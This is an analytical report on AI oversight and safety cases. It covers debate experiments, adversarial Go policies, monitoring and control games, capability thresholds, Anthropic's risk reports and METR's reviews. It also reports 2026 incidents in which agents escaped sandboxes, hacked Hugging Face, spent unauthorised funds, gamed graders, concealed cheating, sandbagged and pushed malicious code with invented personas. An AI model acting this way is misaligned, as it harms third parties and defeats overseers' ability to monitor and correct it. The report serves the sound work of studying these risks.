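The researchers then added a critic, the same model rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest, but avoiding a later collapse is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

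Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap by restricting the judge's reasoning, and its verdicts became unreliable sooner. Allowing the solver to reply to the critic made up for much of the loss, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique.

Without a limit on the length of its critiques, the critic soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when developers train with debate, unless they restrict the players.

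In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The result is encouraging, but they call the test relatively mild and leave the study of misaligned behaviour acquired in training to later work.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

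Experiments with the board game Go show that general ability can be a very misleading guide to who wins, though it has been at least a rough guide so far. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which normally plays far better than any human. Their attacker could find out what KataGo would do in any position but could not read its parameters. It began by playing at random and practised against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo, which did not adapt to it.

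The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had beaten it "fairly easily". It wins against KataGo because it has learned to reach rare positions that KataGo evaluates badly, most of them involving stones that form a ring. Human experts have since copied the method and beaten superhuman programs without a computer's help.

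Elo ratings cannot represent these results. By the formula, a win rate of 97% puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo is far above any amateur, so the attacker should beat amateurs almost every time, but it loses to them. A single rating works only if a player who is stronger against one opponent is stronger against all of them. Engels and colleagues make the same assumption within each role, so their ratings may miss a system that is mediocre in general but has found a weakness in one overseer.

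KataGo's developer added examples of the weakness to its training, and the improved program reliably beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. The developer also included the new attacks in later training. Another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, even when KataGo used the larger search.

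Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games. That attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, so the defence had made attacks harder. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against a defender that searched far more positions than that.

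The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the design was at fault. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem may lie in how these programs learn, because they train by playing against themselves and so rarely face an opponent that plays differently.

They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But each defence worked against only a narrow range of attacks. The program failed to recognise variations that looked almost the same to people, and it kept making mistakes that no competent human would make.

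Go should be an easy case for a defender because the rules are exact, an attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo is far stronger than its opponent. If an AI code reviewer has weaknesses like KataGo's, making it much more capable than the code writer will not be enough.

The same results suggest that a weaker overseer that specialises in one system's habits might catch it misbehaving without matching its general ability. Human experts beat a superhuman program once they knew its weaknesses. But they could study a program that stayed the same and had no reason to hide those weaknesses.

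### From games to real deployments

Practice is probably the most important difference between these experiments and ordinary use. The Go attacker needed an enormous number of games against a fixed opponent. A developer can keep a deployed system from practicing this way by limiting its attempts, changing the reviewer or withholding the reviewer's verdicts. But training a code writer on the reviewer's approval gives it practice at getting past that reviewer.

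An overseer can also score well in a game by behaving in a way that would be useless in practice. Under the rules of the code audit, a reviewer that flagged every program would never lose. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by scoring judges on how they assess correct answers as well as incorrect ones. A test of a real reviewer would need to do the same, and to include a much lower proportion of sabotaged code than any of these games.

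Win rates for single games are also hard to translate into a risk over months of use. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which oversight has to succeed repeatedly and a single failure is permanent. Small chances of failure then add up, as they do when a system gets many tries at getting code past a reviewer. An overseer that wins 90% of its games would look strong in an experiment, but if its failures are independent, it will more likely than not have failed by the seventh game.

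An overseer's loss in one of these games is more informative than a win. If a reviewer misses faults from a model that is only following a prompt and has never practised against it, the reviewer will probably miss more from a system that has practised. A win is weaker evidence because the model may not have tried. One of the models that Engels and colleagues tested often refused to play the escape game, and those refusals are not evidence of how well it could have played.

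All these games also assume that the system is trying to win. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a system that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask a human overseer, who may or may not be paying attention. In one simulation, the system had to cross a grid containing lava. The overseer knew nothing about the destination and, when intervening, picked a random move that avoided the lava. With a shared reward that penalised accidents, the system learned to ask when near danger and reached its goal without an accident.

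In this experiment, a very weak overseer was enough because it needed to know only one thing that the system did not act on, and the system accepted correction. The overseer could intervene only when the system asked, so this setup would not protect against a system that does not ask, however small the capability gap.

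## Capability thresholds and tests set by AI developers

After training a new model, an AI company has to decide whether to release it and whether its own staff can safely use it to write code and run experiments. Several companies have published rules for these decisions. The rules often include a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer must reassess the risk or add safety measures. Below the threshold, the developer can rely on the argument that the model could not do the harm even if it tried (an inability argument).

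That argument depends on tests of what the model can do. Tests of the ability to get past safety measures have an unusual weakness, because a model with that ability might use it to defeat the test. Partly for this reason, and partly because models have improved so quickly, developers now rely less on evidence of what their models cannot do and more on evidence of how they tend to behave.

### Showing that a model is not capable enough

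*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond's owner could feel safe because the robber is a baby who can't walk yet, is in jail, or is firmly committed to obeying the law, or because a reliable security manager says there is no danger. The corresponding arguments that an AI system is safe are inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems became more capable.

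An inability argument has to hold even if the system runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Testing for the harm directly would often be dangerous, so testers use *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that a system could do if it were able to cause the harm. The developer then has to establish five things:

1. The testers have thought of the main ways in which the system, or somebody using it, could cause the harm.
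2. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of them.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on examples of people doing them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.

Success on a proxy task is good evidence of ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out everything the system can do. In one test described in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had set a threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with new *scaffolding*, the software that organises a model's work. This was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard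 setup, which must therefore have been below 214-fold, and so under the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this reason. Testers can give the model easier versions of each task to find out how far it is from the dangerous level. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that better scaffolding would hardly matter. A model that narrowly fails the hardest task has no such margin.

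Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence that weak systems are safe, but doubt that the tests could justify the safety of a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Such a system would probably have some of the abilities that the tests look for, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. A developer cannot avoid this by leaving out the dangerous skills, because many are ordinary professional skills.

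### Inability to scheme

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals while hiding its aims or abilities. The paper distinguishes two inability arguments. *Scheming inability* means the system cannot both work out that deceiving its overseers would serve its goals and act on that conclusion. *Harm inability* means the system may scheme but could not do serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it.

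A system that can scheme is not necessarily dangerous yet, because its reasoning may still be visible. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three levels of visibility. A model might have to write its plan in plain language, where a monitor could read it. A more capable model might disguise the plan in its written reasoning, and a still more capable one might plan without writing anything down. In 2024 they thought leading models were close to being able to reason about scheming, but only visibly. The important threshold for oversight is therefore the point at which a model no longer needs readable text to plan.

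Evidence that a model is unable to scheme does not rule out that somebody trained it to put vulnerabilities in code, which it might do without being able to think of the plan itself. The developer therefore also needs evidence that nobody tampered with the training data, or that other safeguards would catch the vulnerabilities.

Both arguments assume that the developer has listed every relevant ability, has a test for each, and has made the tests realistic enough to predict how the system will behave in use. Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed way to check that the list is complete. In 2024 they also thought that a safety case could not rest mainly on evidence that a model was aligned, because researchers did not agree on how to produce strong evidence of alignment. Within two years, such evidence was a main part of Anthropic's reports.

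### Google's threshold

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind developed a set of tests for whether a model is incapable of scheming. Five measure *stealth*, a model's ability to reason about oversight and act without being noticed. Eleven measure *situational awareness*, its ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment. A model would need both abilities to scheme successfully, so the researchers argued that a model that fails the tests almost certainly could not do severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. That result applies to models available in early 2025, and each later model needs to be tested separately.

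Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's rules on severe risks from its models, defines two capability levels based on a model's situational awareness and its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the lower level when it has enough of both that, without further safety measures, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the upper level when Google still cannot rule this out while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its working notes.

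For the lower level, Google suggested having an automated monitor read the model's reasoning in high-stakes uses inside the company. For the upper level, it suggested only further research. It described both levels as illustrative, and neither affected whether Google could release a model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) turned the lower level into a *tracked capability level*, with almost the same wording. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk of misalignment. These assessments may cover the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences around it, and must take account of high-risk uses inside Google. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Google must find the risk acceptable before it releases the model to the public or puts it to high-risk internal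 use, but not before it develops the model further.

The change gives the threshold practical consequences that it lacked in 2025. However, the new framework has no equivalent of the upper level, at which monitoring the model's reasoning would no longer be enough. Its higher thresholds concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. Google could still discover through the periodic assessments that monitoring had stopped working, but it no longer names this as a threshold.

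The phrase "cannot rule out" makes the threshold depend on the quality of Google's evidence as well as on the model. Read strictly, it is cautious, since a model whose abilities remain unclear after testing would count as having reached the level. But a model could hide the ability by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The phrase "basic oversight mechanisms" is vague. A model might get around one company's basic monitoring but not another's, so two developers using the same wording could reach different verdicts on the same model.

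Google can also accept the risk from a model above the threshold if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm. It could therefore accept a highly capable model based only on evidence about the model's behaviour. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It set no thresholds for undermining safeguards or deliberately underperforming on tests, which it listed as areas for research.

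### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their thresholds and how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

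In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary 2025 code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to assess loss of control as one of four named risks. They also agree to define levels of risk in advance and to guard against models that deceive their evaluators.

Both texts let developers decide how much stealth is too much. A company may therefore meet its duty to set a threshold by choosing one so high that it has little effect on what the company releases. The legal categories also differ from the ones companies use in their own assessments. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* for February (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents.

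### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has assessed the risk that its own models act against its wishes four times in under a year:

| Date of report | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
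| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the October report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that the company's own policy might later impose. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. Anthropic based the report's rating on Opus 4's abilities, its behaviour, and the formal and informal safeguards around the model.

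By February, Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed its policy's threshold for the ability to do AI research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for that threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It called this situation a "gray zone". To avoid depending on such judgements, the company had already promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to an uncertain measurement, but the case suggests that a threshold may be least useful when a model gets close to it.

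The February report makes four main claims about Opus 4.6:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Anthropic looked for such goals in simulated situations, in early use and in the model's internal workings, and found no evidence of them.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that investigation.
4. The model is too limited in unreadable reasoning and in long, complex plans to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's monitoring.

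The first two claims are evidence of alignment. The others are inability arguments, but much narrower than those Clymer and colleagues described. Anthropic now argues that the model could not deceive this particular investigation or get past these particular safeguards. It no longer argues that the model would be harmless without restrictions. The inability arguments now support the other evidence, which would lose much of its value if the model could fake good behaviour.

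Some of the evidence for the third claim comes from routine mistakes. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had available and deleted files by accident, often on the kinds of work for which Anthropic had trained it hardest. A model that makes such mistakes would probably also slip up if it had to keep a secret through thousands of monitored conversations. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since a model could be careless in routine work and still be careful about keeping a secret.

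Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a hidden side task along with its main task while a monitor watches. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would almost certainly be caught. This follows if the model has to succeed repeatedly. Five independent successes in a row would have a probability of

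0.18<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. (Some failures on the test may simply be unfinished side tasks, so the chance of remaining undetected could be higher.) But if one action is enough to do the damage, 18% is not a low figure.

The safeguards also work better against long plans. In February, an automated monitor checked a sample of at least 10% of the requests that most Anthropic staff made to its coding tool. If a plan stretched over 50 requests and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would see at least one of them with probability

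1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> = 99.5%.

It would examine a single harmful request only 10% of the time, and in either case it would still have to recognise the harm. Human review of code and limits on access provide further protection, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested its automated monitoring end to end.

One harm described in the report is that a model could do safety research slightly badly, for example by pursuing unpromising ideas or writing inefficient code. This requires hardly any skill at hiding, because each instance would look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection against it and relies mainly on evidence that the model has no tendency to do it. A capability threshold would not help much here, because any model good enough to do research can also do it badly.

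### The three abilities that matter most

By April, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could often do work that would take a specialist hours or days. In its report on the model, Anthropic generally stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities, except for limits on its reliability and its ability to act covertly. Anthropic concentrated on the model's ability to reason in ways overseers cannot read, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

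If a model's reasoning is unreadable, it could plan something harmful without a monitor seeing the plan. Anthropic accepts that models often leave important things out of their written reasoning, but claims that they cannot do much step-by-step thinking about anything they leave out. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was apparently not storing extra information in its choice of words. Anthropic has not checked this for every kind of task, and some harmful behaviour may need little step-by-step thinking.

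A model also has to keep its plan secret while carrying it out. In SHADE-Arena attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded without detection about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. It was worse at other kinds of secret-keeping. When Anthropic gave it a password and told it never to reveal the password, a persistent questioner could often extract it over a long conversation, as with other recent models.

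Acting carefully and decisively requires recognising good opportunities and leaving bad ones alone. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of success, the model attempted just one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. On a second, private set of tasks, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably judge its chances. That seems fair, but the 35% result still matters, because a model with good judgement could be dangerous even if its average success rate stayed low.

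The three skills are useful only in combination. A model that can plan invisibly but reveals its plan will probably fail, as will one that keeps a secret but acts at the wrong moment. Developers can therefore take some reassurance if a model clearly lacks at least one of them, but improvement in the last missing skill could greatly increase the risk.

Training can affect these skills by accident. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, since that could teach it to write reasoning that looks good. In 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the reasoning. Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect. It judged that its errors in training and monitoring posed no significant danger at this level of capability, but that the same standard would be inadequate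 for more capable models.

Anthropic also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. In February it had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without signs of hidden goals. Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from its predecessor than previous models had been, so their good record was weaker evidence about it. This kind of argument gets weaker as the improvement between models gets larger, which is also when a developer most needs reassurance.

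### Why the rating rose in August

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The other seven concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are, how much harm they would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

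The report distinguishes misalignment known to Anthropic from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because it expects it would have noticed, and is less confident about the context-dependent kind.

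The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that this distinction offers much comfort. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain, and those contexts would include the ones that matter.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic's claims would have supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The higher rating therefore mainly reflects less confidence in the evidence that its models have no dangerous goals, rather than the discovery of such a goal. The report's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

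These possibilities are connected, which makes the overall risk hard to calculate. As thezvi points out, if a model were pervasively misaligned and Anthropic had failed to notice, its safeguards would probably be failing too. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert skills. If it has them, there is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous goal that escapes testing, and an 80% chance that it could then get past the safeguards. If it lacks them, the figures are 1% and 5%. On average, the chance of an undetected goal is 1.95% and the chance of getting past the safeguards is 8.75%. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of about 0.17%, but the correct figure is

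0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.85%,

about five times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case in which the model has strong covert skills.

Anthropic partly allows for this. It calls its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from pervasive, unknown misalignment. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did. The first claim is an inability argument, so Anthropic's case still depends on one even though most of the report is about alignment and safeguards.

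### METR's reviews

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings more readily than with the reasons for them. In its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more like it.

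METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use this evidence, but a developer cannot have it before release. It is also weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. There would be no such evidence for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally.

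*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

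That disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant as an early warning should be crossed while the risk is still low, so the low risk is no reason to think the models had not crossed it. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. thezvi found the new wording acceptable but harder to interpret, and expects companies to revise a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Developers need to be able to correct a badly chosen threshold, but if they do so just as a model reaches it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the threshold was really wrong or the developer is making an excuse.

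### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, and it could also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's case needs tests of both alignment and ability. If a model sandbagged on the tests of covert skills, Anthropic would wrongly conclude that the model could not fake the alignment tests.

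Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was in a test or in training, and this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with harmful requests. In response, Anthropic made its tests more realistic by using the same instructions and tools as in ordinary work and basing some scenarios on real high-stakes tasks. It also adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress signs that the model believed it was being tested, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this adjustment. Finally, it looked at real use, which doesn't have to be made to look realistic. Anthropic thought these steps were adequate for Opus 4.6, but METR asked for a deeper investigation.

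A test may not reveal a model's goals even if the model does not realise it is being tested. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might believe an opportunity to misbehave is real but not worth the risk. It might also misbehave so rarely that testers would probably miss it. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 situations, a thousand tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, whereas a million real uses would produce about 100 cases. Running many more tests helps to catch such rare misbehaviour, but making them more realistic does not.

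Balesni and colleagues suggest that a developer could address sandbagging by arguing that the model is incapable of it, monitoring the model for signs that it intends to sandbag, or training it to do its best on similar tasks. Training works well when the developer has examples at least as good as what the model can truly do. Anthropic makes a related argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to hold back in mathematics and programming because the company had trained it hard to do well at both, but that sandbagging was harder to rule out on tests of sabotage.

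Training is hard to use in tests of secret-keeping. If Anthropic trained a model to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model would probably become better at it than it would ever have been otherwise, and the test would exaggerate the danger. Anthropic would prefer to give a model a hidden goal through training and see whether it reveals the goal during realistic work. Its April tests instead put the secret in the model's instructions, which may have made it harder to keep.

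Anthropic instead looked at the pattern of scores. Mythos Preview was somewhat better than earlier models at hidden side tasks, roughly in line with its general improvement. To fake this result, it would have had to aim for a score that was neither too high nor suspiciously low. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other tests of covert skills, which surprised Anthropic. In a separate test of AI research ability, the model deliberately submitted a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic still thought sandbagging unlikely, because such a well-judged strategy would probably have left traces in the model's written reasoning.

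This reply is nearly circular because it depends on the model being unable to plan deception without writing about it, which is one of the things the tests are meant to establish. Balesni and colleagues warn against this, saying that a developer cannot argue that a model is incapable of sandbagging while testing it for the skills that sandbagging requires. Anthropic has some independent evidence, such as the paraphrasing test and the model's ordinary mistakes. A model would have less obvious reason to fake those, but they are also less direct evidence about deception.

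A better check is to train or instruct models to misbehave and see whether investigators can detect it. In one exercise, Anthropic's automated auditor identified the problem in 7 out of 10 models without human help. One of the three it missed passively held back on research, which Anthropic says investigators could mistake for a lack of ability. In another exercise, people working with an automated auditor found all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, without wrongly flagging either of the two that had not. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and the models in these exercises were weaker than the ones whose safety was in question.

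## Incidents in which AI systems got past safety measures

During 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, made a payment with somebody else's money and switched off software meant to monitor them. Nobody had asked them to do these things, so the incidents provide evidence about motive that games and staged tests cannot. They are weaker evidence about ability, because the people running the agents had often left important safety measures off.

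### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Some of the agents escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents obtained login details and a limited amount of private data, and some of them copied private test material to a public page. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

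The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put in more effort. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

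Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) says that OpenAI's full report in August found that some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour. This weakens his second claim more than his first, because the agents were hiding a cheat rather than a goal of their own. They also had some awareness that somebody might object. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added that it would serve the goal.

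OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found ways to communicate and divided up the work. Some refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. Another hesitated until a different agent told it to go ahead. Copies of a model can therefore behave quite differently in the same situation, which slightly weakens the worry that a fault in one will appear in all, although the refusals did not stop the other agents.

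Escaping took considerable skill, since the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws. Going unnoticed took less skill, partly because OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' reasoning but did not run it on this test. One of its teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related outage in July did not realise what it meant.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with the hindsight of the investigation, and the agents had not been trying to get past that monitor. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. It also found that a model can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it runs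 with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

### Cheating that earned a reward

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a research agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead, and the second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

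Another June case involved a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In the hospital case, OpenAI used another AI model to grade the agent's answers. This grader marked some of them correct and did not consistently object to how the agent had got the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks earlier training taught OpenAI's agents to cheat in this way, because a scoring program rewards cheating that it fails to detect. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, and training reinforced it.

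This is a failure under optimisation, like that of the code writer rewarded for passing review. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and tests. But graders can misbehave too. In a case from 6 October, one tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, while testing seven models on a hacking exercise in which they were supposed to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

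AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The incident therefore doesn't show how well those filters work. AISI had isolated the exercise from its own systems, and no agent tried to break that isolation. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

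Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public offers of help and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would go beyond the exercise.

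AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a setup mistake made it appear that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the necessary instructions. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told to leave the public internet alone, so it did not tell them. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

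A single attentive person stopped the malicious code. This is a counterexample to the idea that an overseer must be as capable as the system it oversees, though AISI thought several of the attempts came close to succeeding.

### Reasoning that excuses an attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it believed they were, the attack resulted partly from a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the episode with a simulated internet.

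They took the summary that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its work, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, when asked directly, the model said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

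Ignorance therefore explains little of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's separate analysis described severe overreach and dishonesty.

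Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the exception, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better partly because it more often recognised a possible test of its alignment. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware that the environment was simulated. Such awareness may also affect the other results to some extent, since a model that correctly recognises a simulation harms nobody by attacking. But it less easily explains the difference between what a model said and what it did when it had the same information both times.

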